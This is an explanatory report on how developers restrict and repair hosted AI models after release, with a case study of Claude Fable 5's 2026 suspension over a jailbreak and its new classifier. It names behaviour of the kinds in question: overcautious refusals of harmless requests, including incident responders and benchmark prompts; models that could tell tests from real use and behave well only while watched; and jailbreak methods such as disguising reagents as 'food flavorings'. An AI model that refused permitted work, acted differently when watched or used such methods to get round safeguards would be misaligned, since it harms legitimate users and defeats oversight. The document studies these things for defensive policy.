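# Restricting access to AI models and repairing their safeguards after release

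## What can be changed on a model that is already in use

An AI developer that releases a model usually keeps control of it. People use ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini over the internet, while the model runs on computers operated by the developer or a cloud company. If the model proves more dangerous than the developer thought, the developer can withdraw it, but that also cuts off everyone who uses it for harmless work. The developer can also take smaller steps, such as verifying users' identities, admitting only approved users, banning accounts, capping use, switching off a feature, adding a filter or changing how the model behaves. O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) named such steps "deployment corrections" and classified them in a report of the same name for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy.

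The danger may be catastrophic, such as help with building a biological weapon, or everyday, such as spam or bad advice to someone in distress. A safeguard is anything that stops people using a model for harm, whether the developer trained it into the model or placed it around it.

### The parts of a hosted model

A request and its response pass through several parts of the service, and the developer can change each part separately. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compared the documentation of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon Web Services as of May 2026. Fifteen of twenty ways to monitor, verify or restrict a model in use already had some commercial version in production.

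The first thing a developer can change is the account system, which ties each request to a person, or to a company whose software calls the model through an API (application programming interface, the channel by which one program sends requests to another). The developer can ban users, require proof of identity or sort them into tiers. An allowlist limits access to approved users. A trusted access program gives vetted people or organisations a less restricted model than the public gets. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), which covers the company's protections against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, describes such a program. Staff manually check whether an applicant organisation is legitimate and how well it protects information, and those that pass can use models without the filters on weapons-related answers.

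Developers can also change the usage cap, or rate limit, which is the number of requests, turns or hours a user gets in a given time. Ansari records that Anthropic's published caps ranged from 50 requests a minute on Tier 1 to 4,000 on Tier 4. Developers already use caps for billing and to share out computing power, so they can tighten one without building new systems.

The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the developer, or the company behind an app, places ahead of the user's message. Changing it only requires editing text. The instructions can also change during a conversation. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes a service that detects a likely attempt to make spam or malware and automatically adds instructions to steer the answer.

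A model consists of its weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine what text the model produces for a given input. In a refusal, the model itself declines a request because of its training or its instructions. To change behaviour at this level, the developer can fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples, or replace it with an earlier version. O'Brien and colleagues point out that retraining with reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard method of shaping behaviour, steers a model away from dangerous answers without removing its ability to give them. This makes it possible to jailbreak a model, which means prompting it in a way that gets it to do what its safeguards should prevent. A universal jailbreak works for a whole class of harmful requests.

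Many models also have tools, such as web search, a place to run code, or control of a computer's mouse and keyboard. The developer can withdraw a tool from everybody or only from suspect accounts. Before Anthropic launched its computer-control tool, it prepared to withdraw the tool from suspect accounts, because tests had shown that it could help people produce and distribute spam.

A classifier is a separate, usually smaller AI system that scans the requests sent to a model or the answers it produces and blocks those it scores as harmful. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the company's first version cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. It also used 23.7% more computing power and raised refusals of harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points. Attackers got past it by having the model disguise its answers, for example by calling chemical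 reagents "food flavorings", so that the answer looked harmless when the classifier scanned it alone. The newer version scores the request and the answer together. To limit the computing this needs, a lightweight check that reuses the model's internal calculations screens all traffic, and only suspicious exchanges go on to a more powerful classifier. This reduces the added computing to about 1%, and in a month of live traffic the system refused 0.05% of harmless requests.

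A false positive is a harmless request or user that a safeguard blocks by mistake. Developers knowingly accept some false positives. They can set a classifier to block a band of probably harmless requests so that fewer harmful ones get through. This band, called the safety margin, can be wide. *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen*, a June 2026 news article from Understanding AI, reports that its writer asked Claude Fable 5 "What is protein?" and triggered a switch to a less capable model.

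### Five kinds of restriction

O'Brien and colleagues group the measures by what they take away from users. The right-hand column below adds the part of the service that each kind mainly acts on.

| Kind of restriction | Measures | Part of the service |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Blocking particular people or groups; admitting only an allowlist | Accounts |
| Frequency | Caps on prompts, on calls to other software, on the number of users, or on the number of applications built on the model | Usage caps |
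| Capabilities or features | Shorter memory within a conversation; forced restarts; no fine-tuning by customers; output filters; training a dangerous ability away; less autonomy | Classifiers, weights, tools and settings |
| Use cases | A ban on high-stakes applications; narrower versions of the model; limits on tools | Accounts, weights, tools |
| Shutdown | Removal from the market; cutting the power; destroying the model; no return without independent review | The whole service |

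The category a restriction belongs to is a poor guide to how soon it will work, because one category can include very different measures. For example, filtering outputs and training an ability away both restrict capabilities. But a filter sits outside the model and can be deployed by itself, while training changes the model's weights and may cause new faults that take time to find.

O'Brien and colleagues expect developers to combine these tools, and some combinations reduce the disruption. For example, a developer can cut off public access but use an allowlist to keep the model running for emergency services or power companies. They also distinguish containment, which limits the spread of harm, from remediation, which fixes the cause. If someone is using the model to design a pathogen, the developer can contain the harm by disabling that person's account, and remediate the cause by changing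 the model so that nobody can get such a design from it. If the user has already circulated the design, containment of that incident has failed, but remediation still prevents the next one.

A model can be shut down permanently or temporarily, as with the suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Shutdown is least disruptive when a model is new. Microsoft pulled its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta pulled its science model Galactica after three days, before customers depended on either. Later on, a shutdown can break other companies' products, and in some industries people could die as a result. O'Brien and colleagues worry that developers will become less willing to pull a model as customers depend on it more, which is a large part of why they argue for having narrower measures ready.

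### Why published weights escape most of these measures

Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. Users run the model on their own machines, where the developer cannot ban them or cap their usage, and they can leave out any filter that comes with the download. O'Brien and colleagues therefore limit their scheme to hosted models, calling the restrictions "largely unenforceable" on open ones.

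*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two releases by OpenAI. When an April 2025 update of GPT-4o was excessively flattering and encouraged self-harm, the company restored the previous version. It cannot do this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month, because nobody can recall the downloaded copies.

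Safeguards inside the weights are included when a model is downloaded, but users can train them away. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites an early demonstration by Lermen and colleagues, who undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, a Meta model from 2023, for under $200 of computing. Other researchers did something similar to a hosted model through the fine-tuning service its developer offered to customers. Hosting a model therefore doesn't fully protect its safeguards, though the developer can close the fine-tuning service afterwards.

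*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, by Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), is the newest account. It was written for Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer that publishes model weights. They observe that identity checks, limits on inputs and outputs, and oversight of deployment all depend on controlling the interface between the user and the model. A developer can publish a repaired version of an open-weight model, but the repair works only where others choose to install it. The largest models need costly hardware and expertise to run and retrain, which keeps many people from modifying them, but one skilled team can strip the safeguards and publish the result for everyone else.

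A company that hosts an open-weight model for others can still ban accounts and filter answers on its own service, although a banned user can download the model or go to another host. Stronger measures are available before release. Tse and colleagues report that models trained without hazardous material resist harmful fine-tuning far better than models patched afterwards, though users can still supply them with dangerous information. A developer can also delay releasing the weights, because a release cannot be undone. Vetted security partners tested GLM-5.3 first, hosted access followed, and the weights were released last.

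### Why dangers surface after release

Open publication thus relies on testing before release to find nearly all of a model's dangers, and testing misses some. O'Brien and colleagues give several reasons. Testing methods are immature, and a general-purpose model has more uses than anyone can try. Some dangers appear only when the model interacts with other software, other models, or inventive criminals. Some harms take months to develop. A deceptive model might also recognise a test and behave well until it ends. That was conjecture in 2023, but Tse and colleagues now describe frontier models as increasingly able to tell tests from real use.

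The format of a test can also make its results misleading. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) reports that measured safety can differ by about 5 to 20 percentage points depending on whether a test uses multiple-choice or open-ended questions. It also finds that testing a model only with direct requests misrepresents how safe it is as an agent, a system in which the model works through many steps with tools. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), several developers released new models in 2025 with stronger safeguards as a precaution, announcing that they could not rule out that further testing would show the models had crossed a danger threshold.

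Even a perfect test would go out of date, because people keep finding ways to get more from the same weights. Ansari describes two ways to do this on hosted services. One is to use more computing on each answer, by letting the model reason for longer or by sampling many attempts. In Ansari's illustration, an ability that would take 10^26 arithmetic operations of training in a model that answers in one pass might take only 10^24 in a system that compensates with more computing per answer. The other is to run the model in a loop with tools and a lasting memory, so that part of the ability lies in the surrounding software.

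O'Brien and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which a small change leads to serious harm. After a long safe period, a company raises its cap on prompts per hour because users have asked for it, without changing the model's weights. Agents that used to stall a few minutes into each hour now run without a break. Startups sell them widely, and opposition forces use them to destabilise a small country. The company restores the cap for everyone except safety-critical customers on an allowlist, then spends several months identifying the culprits before lifting the cap again.

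### How fast developers expect to act

Apart from legal duties, some companies have published how quickly they think repairs should be made. Microsoft's *Incident response readiness for AI systems*, guidance for organisations that run such systems, divides the work into three stages.

- In the first hour, responders contain the harm. They block inputs known to be bad, turn on content filters or restrict access. At least one such action should be possible within 60 minutes of declaring an incident, before anyone knows the cause.
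- In the first 24 hours, they widen the block to related variants, with software searching for patterns because manual review cannot keep up.
- Over the following days or weeks, they fix the source by updating classifiers, adjusting the model or changing the wider system.

Monitoring follows each stage because an AI model may answer the same prompt differently tomorrow, so a single good answer proves little. An ordinary software bug gives the same wrong result every time, so one test can confirm the repair. Microsoft also warns in its security blog against keeping the first hour's block lists as the permanent solution, since attackers adapt to them.

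In May 2025, Anthropic gave a compatible estimate of how long it takes to fix weapons-related jailbreaks. It estimated that adjusting its classifiers often takes 1 to 10 days, while attacks that call for a new kind of defence take weeks to months. In its trials, making a new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took 1 to 2 hours, but deploying it could add days.

These figures are plans and estimates, and they are weak evidence of performance under pressure. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, says existing approaches to incident response do not fit the risks of frontier AI. It calls for playbooks on when to revoke API access or return to an earlier version of a model, and for exercises to test the playbooks before companies adopt them widely.

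### Time to effect and remaining risk

The measures can be compared by their time to effect and their remaining risk. Time to effect is the time from learning of the danger to the measure working on live traffic. It excludes the period before anyone notices the danger, which can be long. Microsoft warns that organisations without suitable monitoring may first hear of an incident from social media or customer complaints. Remaining risk is the harm still expected once the measure is in place, including harm that moves to other accounts or features.

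An invented example shows how the two trade off. Suppose that people use a model for 100 harmful acts a day. Measure A works after 1 day and stops 60% of them. Measure B works after 14 days and stops 95%. If *r* is the number of acts a day, *d* the delay in days, *s* the share stopped and *T* the period, then

acts that still happen = *r* × *d* + *r* × (1 − *s*) × (*T* − *d*).

| Response | Calculation over 30 days | Harmful acts |
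|---|---|---|
| None | 30 × 100 | 3,000 |
| A alone | 1 × 100 + 29 × 40 | 1,260 |
| B alone | 14 × 100 + 16 × 5 | 1,480 |
| A, then B from day 14 | 1 × 100 + 13 × 40 + 16 × 5 | 700 |

Over a month, the weak, quick measure (A) does better than the strong, slow one (B). B catches up after about 36 days, when 95 × (*T* − 14) equals 60 × (*T* − 1), and its lead then grows by 35 acts a day. Using both is far better than using either alone, which is the logic behind Microsoft's stages. Most of the benefit of adding A comes from the 13 days before B is ready.

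The example leaves out displacement. Suppose A is a round of account bans and B is a change to the model that applies to every account. If a third of the acts that A blocks return through new accounts, A actually stops 40%, and 1,840 acts happen over the month instead of 1,260. B, at 1,480, is then the better choice even within 30 days.

It also treats all acts as equally bad. Suppose that 5 of the 100 daily acts do most of the damage, and that the people behind them are skilled enough to get around A entirely. Then 150 serious acts happen under A and 74 under B. How long a gap is tolerable also depends on the kind of harm. Anthropic assumes that an amateur trying to build a weapon would need dozens of answers over weeks or months, so a jailbreak that works for a day gives limited help. It can therefore tolerate brief gaps, and it expects highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks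 to be available on no more than one day in every five to ten. If a single answer is enough to do the damage, a one-day gap may be too long.

Finally, the example leaves out false positives. At the 0.05% refusal rate of Anthropic's newer classifiers, a service with a million harmless requests a day would wrongly refuse 500 of them, five times the number of harmful acts in the example. A hurried repair can raise the rate. When Anthropic tested fast retraining of a classifier, false positives on a set of advanced biology questions rose from 17.9% to 21.5%.

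Safeguards sometimes block people who are trying to limit harm. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) describes what happened in July 2026 after an autonomous AI agent broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The company's responders wanted AI help to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker. Hosted frontier models refused because the records contained real attack commands, so the team completed the analysis with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model it ran on its own machines.

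## Adding a new classifier: Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, suspended it three days later because of a US government order, and brought it back on 1 July with an additional classifier. Officials feared severe misuse, specifically that foreign adversaries could get past the model's safeguards and use it for cyberattacks.

### Release, suspension and return

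Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 have the same weights and differ only in their safeguards. According to Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), requests to Fable 5 on certain topics go to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model. The safeguards activated in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Mythos 5 lacks some of these safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of organisations that defend computer networks or run infrastructure, through Project Glasswing.

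Anthropic had expected people to attack the safeguards. In the month before launch, it doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on them. The US government, the UK AI Security Institute, private testers and Anthropic's own teams then spent thousands of hours trying to break the safeguards. Nobody found a universal jailbreak, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company also began keeping Fable customers' data for 30 days so it could investigate any successful jailbreak.

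Reports of bypasses appeared within days of the launch (Schneier, *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days*, 2026). The bypass that led to the suspension came from researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic. They got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities (flaws an attacker can use to break in) and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Amazon reportedly told Anthropic first (ITPro, *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems*). On the evening of Thursday 11 June, it took its findings to the Trump administration. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

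Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at the company told Axios that at 1 pm Eastern Time officials gave it 90 minutes to do so and did not explain the threat. At 5:21 pm Anthropic received an order placing both models under export controls. Users had lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 pm, roughly a day after Amazon's call.

The government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 first, on 26 June, to a set of US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and the next day Fable 5 returned worldwide on Anthropic's own services. Customers who used it through Amazon, Google or Microsoft waited longer.

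### How a partial restriction became a full suspension

The government had barred access by foreign nationals rather than ordering a general shutdown, as CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out. The ban included people living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees, because US export rules treat giving controlled technology to a noncitizen as an export wherever that person is. In principle, Anthropic could have kept serving American citizens. But the order took effect immediately, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. It therefore cut off all users of a model that it said it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

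Nationality is hard to infer from what an AI company normally knows about its users. An internet address suggests which country someone is in, and a payment card suggests where they bank, but neither shows citizenship. Business accounts are harder still, because one account may serve thousands of employees or an app that anyone can use. Anthropic would have needed identity documents from the people using each account, and it could not collect those in an evening.

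Mythos 5 probably returned sooner partly because this problem was smaller. Its users were a limited number of known organisations, so the government could approve them by name. In effect, they were already on an allowlist, which Fable 5 did not have. The same was true of the approved customers to whom OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol.

*Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), which the Washington think tank CNAS published while Fable 5 was still offline, includes access based on verified identity among the responses open to a government. This option comes between repairing the safeguards and cutting off the public. The law firm Greenberg Traurig likewise tells developers and their customers, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, to consider whether they need controls that establish users' nationality.

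Such controls would have helped more with obeying the order than with removing the danger behind it. A jailbreak works equally well for an American criminal, and a foreign intelligence service can obtain an American's account. Checking nationality would have preserved access for many legitimate users, but anyone who passed the check could still have used the jailbreak, so blocking it required a change to the safeguards.

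### The repair and the safety margin

During the suspension, Anthropic worked with the government to train a classifier that recognises and blocks the behaviour described in Amazon's report. When it blocks a request, the system tells the user and sends the request to Opus 4.8. False positives therefore disrupt users less than outright refusals would, because users still get an answer, though from a weaker model.

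Anthropic added the classifier to others that it had already set with a wider safety margin than for any earlier model. A request had to look clearly safe to get through, and the company knew this would frustrate users.

The margin also reduces what an attacker gains from a successful jailbreak. Anthropic distinguishes two kinds that are less serious than a universal jailbreak. A minor jailbreak gets a request past the classifier, but the request lies within the margin and is very unlikely to do harm. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one dangerous behaviour. Anthropic classifies every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by the end of June, including Amazon's, as minor.

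A wide margin therefore makes reports of bypasses harder to interpret. Someone who gets a blocked request answered has defeated a safeguard but may have obtained nothing dangerous. A wider margin makes more of these harmless bypasses possible, and outsiders cannot easily tell them from serious ones without knowing which requests the developer considers dangerous.

Anthropic published those lines shortly after the model returned. The company sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories and calls two of them "dual use" because the same work can help both attackers and defenders.

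| Category | Examples | Intended treatment in Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware and other malware; moving stolen data; sabotage of power or water systems | Block all |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, in which specialists try to break into a system to assess it; writing exploits; finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models would miss | Block until Anthropic can limit access to known good actors |
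| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems; finding vulnerabilities that other models or tools can already find | Allow many, but block a large share as a safety margin |
| Benign use | Debugging; secure coding; installing patches; analysing logs; taking malware apart to study it | Allow, apart from false positives |

Whether a request in the high-risk category is harmful depends heavily on who is asking. A company may hire specialists to attack its own network, and their requests can look exactly like a criminal's. Anthropic cannot tell the two apart well enough, so it blocks both, which makes its classifiers broader than they would otherwise need to be. Its limited knowledge of its users also turned an order about foreigners into a shutdown for everyone.

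Vulnerability finding can fall into either dual-use category, depending on what other models can do. If several available models can find a flaw, Anthropic thinks it is better to let Fable 5 help defenders find and fix it. If only Fable 5 can find it, Anthropic wants the request blocked. A classifier has to decide before anyone knows what the model will find, which is one reason to expect it to wrongly block some requests and wrongly allow others.

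### What the 99% figure measures

Anthropic reported that the new classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. In a very small share of cases, the model may still give some information, which the company says is too general to help an attacker. But the classifier also flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often, causing more interruptions to ordinary work. Anthropic published no rate for these false positives, so outsiders cannot calculate how many harmless requests the classifier blocks for each harmful one.

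The 99% figure measures how well the classifier catches the technique it was built to catch. Anthropic did not say how many attempts it tested or how far they departed from Amazon's original. The figure does not measure how well the classifier stops attackers who use a different approach or who vary the known one until something gets through, so it gives little idea of how many jailbreaks remain.

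Even for the known technique, the share of attempts blocked differs from the share of attackers stopped. If exactly 1% of attempts succeed and each attempt is independent, someone who tries 69 times has an even chance of succeeding at least once, and someone who tries 100 times has a 63% chance. In practice, monitoring can detect repeated attempts. Anthropic also says that what gets through is not very useful.

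Tests with other methods give a better idea of the safeguards as a whole. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), published by the research organisation FAR.AI on 29 July, estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably jailbreak each of four leading models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for less than $300, while Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks. This is independent evidence that Fable 5 was well protected after its return, but it does not isolate the new classifier's contribution, because the model had several other layers of protection, most of which it had at launch.

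The safeguards can still be broken. According to CNAS, which cites Anthropic's documentation, the UK AI Security Institute developed a jailbreak for single exchanges with Fable 5 within hours and extended it to longer agent tasks within days. In April, the institute found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in six hours. Anthropic says that making any model fully resistant to jailbreaks is probably impossible.

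It therefore also looks for misuse after the model has answered. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes one method, in use since June. After each answer, the system adds a short instruction asking the model to assess the conversation. The assessment records whether the request was potentially harmful, what kind of harm it involved, whether the model refused, and how urgently a person should review the exchange. This needs little extra computing because the model has already processed the conversation.

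On Fable 5, the method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. Zhang and colleagues say it revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had missed. The percentages measure agreement with another classifier, so they do not account for harm that both miss. The method also flags a conversation only after the user has received an answer, so a flag can lead to a ban or a better classifier but cannot block that answer.

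### How much danger there was to remove

The government said little publicly about its reasons. Anthropic says the order contained no specific details, and much of what the public knows comes from officials who spoke to reporters anonymously. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* reports that the central concern was that if researchers in the United States could jailbreak the model within days, foreign adversaries could too. An official told Axios that the administration did not regard other companies' models as national security threats because they fell short of the standard Mythos had set.

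Mythos had given officials reason to worry because it could find several vulnerabilities by itself and combine them into a complete attack. Kahn (2026) notes in Fortune that it was also the first model to finish both simulated networks that the UK AI Security Institute used to test hacking ability. Fable 5 had the same abilities, and only its safeguards kept the public from using them. On this view, an early bypass was alarming even if it had produced nothing remarkable, because it suggested that the safeguards were weak.

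Anthropic responded by testing whether less capable models could do the same tasks that Fable 5 had done through the bypass. Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model, could all identify the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. All eight models that Anthropic tried on the single exploit demonstration matched Fable 5, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic concluded that Amazon had obtained routine defensive work that Fable 5's safeguards blocked only as a precaution.

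The comparison is strong evidence that these results gave attackers little they could not get elsewhere, but weaker evidence about the technique itself. Katie Moussouris, founder of the security company Luta Security, reviewed Amazon's paper at Anthropic's request and reported that the researchers had tested the technique on software with publicly known flaws and on new code in which they had planted flaws. Neither test shows whether the technique would have helped someone find serious unknown flaws, where a stronger model might have made a difference. Anthropic says that the technique exposed no ability unique to Mythos, but only Anthropic and those with access to the report could check this.

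Moussouris went further than Anthropic. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she argued that the researchers had made ordinary defensive requests, and that no developer could block such requests without making the model worse at repairing software. She also argued that the controls would hinder defenders without stopping attackers, because foreign and open-weight models beyond the reach of US export controls would soon have similar abilities. Willison (2026) quotes a report in The Atlantic in which she said that Anthropic was not paying her. She has long experience of the subject and helped renegotiate international export rules that had accidentally covered defensive security work.

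She was partly right. Anthropic blocked the reported technique almost completely, so the behaviour could be repaired in that narrow sense. But the repair made the model less useful for debugging, as she had predicted.

The security community largely took her side. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, organised an open letter to the Commerce Secretary and the National Cyber Director. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reports that about 100 security professionals had signed it by 15 June, and nearly 150 by the next day. The signatories accepted that Mythos-class models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but said they were "not uniquely good". Defenders were already using other models for the same work. SC Media's *100 plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access* reports that the letter also urged the government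 to assume that adversaries already had frontier models or ones nearly as powerful. Stamos told Axios that the order set a precedent against American models doing defensive security research.

The number of signatures shows how many specialists depended on such tools, but it adds less to the technical argument, because Moussouris acknowledged that her colleagues had not read Amazon's paper. She believed she was the only outside expert who had.

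Anthropic's relations with the administration further complicated the dispute. In March the Pentagon had declared the company a "supply chain risk" after Anthropic refused contract terms that would have allowed any lawful military use of its models. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat who supports some limits on exporting frontier models, told CyberScoop that this hostility raised questions about whether national security was the real motive for the order. Others thought Anthropic had provoked it. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes a security researcher who argued that if a company describes its product as a munition, a government will eventually believe it. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that officials would never have issued the order if Anthropic had moved to repair the safeguards or pause access instead of dismissing the report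 as an isolated case.

Researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, which had imposed the controls, eventually tested both the old and new versions of the safeguards. According to Anthropic, they agreed that the safeguards were extraordinarily strong. This judgement favours Anthropic and reached the public through the company, so it carries less weight than a published evaluation would. But if it also applies to the old version, the safeguards that worried officials in June were already good.

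On the available evidence, the new classifier probably removed little risk, because Amazon's technique had added little. Its design also suggests a small effect, because the requests it blocks go to Opus 4.8, one of the models that could find the same vulnerabilities. Opus 4.8 has its own safeguards, but the classifier can at most deny an attacker the capabilities that Fable 5 has and Opus 4.8 lacks. Anthropic's tests found no difference between the two models on the tasks in Amazon's report.

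The repair took much longer than the shutdown. The classifier reached users 19 days after the order, whereas Anthropic had estimated in 2025 that adjusting a classifier often takes 1 to 10 days. The difference does not show exactly how long the engineering took, because Anthropic could not bring the model back until the government lifted the controls, and it did not say when the classifier was ready. While Fable 5 was offline, nobody could misuse it, but its legitimate users also had to wait, including the defenders whom Stamos and Moussouris had in mind.

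### A scale for rating jailbreaks

Anthropic and the government had no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic began to draft one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners, and published an early version in July as the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, or CJS. The five levels are CJS-0 (none, or informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below it.

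Assessors score a jailbreak on four axes and add the scores to reach a level.

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available. Output that speeds up experts scores higher than output that only helps novices. If an expert has to sort good results from bad ones, the score falls.
- Breadth is how many targets or kinds of attack the same technique works on. A technique that works on a single vulnerability scores zero.
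- Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack, for someone who already knows it.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could learn the technique. One that is already public gets the full score, while one that took specialists months to find, or that a trusted researcher has kept confidential, can score zero.

A jailbreak with zero capability gain is rated CJS-0 without further scoring, however widely known or easy to use it is.

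In all other cases, the total sets a minimum level. Assessors can raise the level if they think the formula understates the danger, but they cannot lower it. They might raise it because one output was severe enough on its own, such as an unknown critical flaw in widely used software, because the developer has no quick repair, or because the jailbreak becomes worse when combined with others. The rule stops a company from using its discretion to downplay an inconvenient result, but it gives less protection earlier, when someone has to score each axis.

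Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a flaw in a widely used logging component that became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found Log4Shell that month, when no other tool could, the jailbreak would have received a high rating. A jailbreak that leads to the same discovery today is rated CJS-0, because every security scanner already detects the flaw. SecurityBrief New Zealand concludes that a jailbreak counts as severe only if it goes beyond what is already widely available or makes an attack materially easier.

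Based on Anthropic's own findings, the Amazon technique would probably be rated CJS-0 by this standard, since weaker models could produce the same results. The scale might not have ended the argument in June, because it rates what a jailbreak unlocks, while officials were also worried about what the bypass revealed about the barrier around Mythos's abilities. Its most important axis also depends on comparisons with other models. Anthropic had the staff and access to run these comparisons immediately, but the government may not have.

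The moving baseline has another weakness. As rival models improve, more of what a jailbreak unlocks will be available elsewhere, so its rating will fall. That makes sense for deciding how urgently one developer should act, because fixing one model achieves little when others provide the same ability. But if every developer reasons this way, a dangerous ability that can be unlocked in several models could receive a low rating from each developer.

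CNAS had proposed its own four axes a few days before Anthropic announced its plan. The two schemes overlap but are not identical.

| Question about the jailbreak | Anthropic's axis | CNAS's axis |
|---|---|---|
| How dangerous is what it unlocks, compared with what is already available? | Capability gain | Unlocks |
| How many kinds of request does it work on? | Breadth | Universality |
| Does it last through long conversations and agent tasks? | None | Depth |
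| How much work is needed to turn it into an attack? | Ease of weaponization | None |
| How many people could obtain or reproduce it? | Discoverability | Diffusion |

Depth matters for a model like Fable 5 because its lead over other models grows with the length of the task, so a jailbreak that fails after one answer doesn't give access to most of that lead. CNAS also differs on who should assess jailbreaks. It wants CAISI and the National Security Agency to receive reports, reproduce each attack, test it on models across the industry and base the response on the results. That would give the government its own evidence about other models, which it appears to have lacked when it issued the order.

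### Developments since July

The scale has influenced Anthropic's own reporting. *Made with Fable 5.1*, the company's 1 September announcement of an upgraded model, reports that tests by Anthropic and outside organisations had found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1, Fable 5 or Opus 5, another model released over the summer. "Critical" is the scale's top level, so the statement does not rule out jailbreaks of high or medium severity. It is unclear whether Amazon, Microsoft or Google has adopted the scale.

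It is equally unclear what later happened to the monitoring team. On 30 June Anthropic said it was setting up a team to provide 24-hour monitoring of the main channels for reporting jailbreaks. It also opened a program on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, where researchers can submit jailbreaks of Fable 5. It promised to begin deploying preliminary measures against the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it had confirmed their severity, but set no limit on how long confirmation may take. Constant monitoring can shorten the time before someone reads a report, but it would have helped less with the disagreement in June, when Anthropic had seen the evidence and did not think it serious.

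Much more is publicly known about the false positives. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* notes that users were already complaining at launch that the model was too restrictive. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some of their prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8. On one test, ProgramBench, the fallback rate was 100%.

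The new classifier added to the frustration. Three days after the model's return, the Russian news article *Ждали прорыва — получили цензуру* ("They expected a breakthrough and got censorship"; Antipov, 2026) described the classifier as blocking programmers' requests that posed no real threat. Some users concluded that Anthropic had weakened the model itself. According to *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, a post on a software developer's blog (paddo, 2026), an outside testing company soon found that the weights had not changed, but that a classifier was passing the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8.

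Anthropic loosened the restrictions over the following months. In July it gave Opus 5 the same cybersecurity safeguards as Fable 5, but relaxed the treatment of vulnerabilities in source code. In August it announced better biology safeguards for Fable 5, which interrupt harmless questions about medicine and elementary biology 85% less often than at launch. Requests about life sciences research still go to an Opus model.

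The larger change for programmers came with Fable 5.1, when users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, could expect about 60% fewer interruptions per session from the cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic was also under commercial pressure. In Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), the founder of a company that directs customers' requests to different AI models said its users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interruptions.

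The 60% reduction came partly from more accurate classifiers and partly from a change in what Anthropic wanted them to block. Anthropic did not say how much came from each. Fable 5.1 may search source code for vulnerabilities, but requests to write exploits or carry out penetration tests still go to an Opus model. The new rule appears to permit most of what Amazon's researchers obtained in June, except the exploit demonstration. Anthropic had trained a classifier to block this behaviour two months earlier, but had since decided that defenders should have access to much of it.

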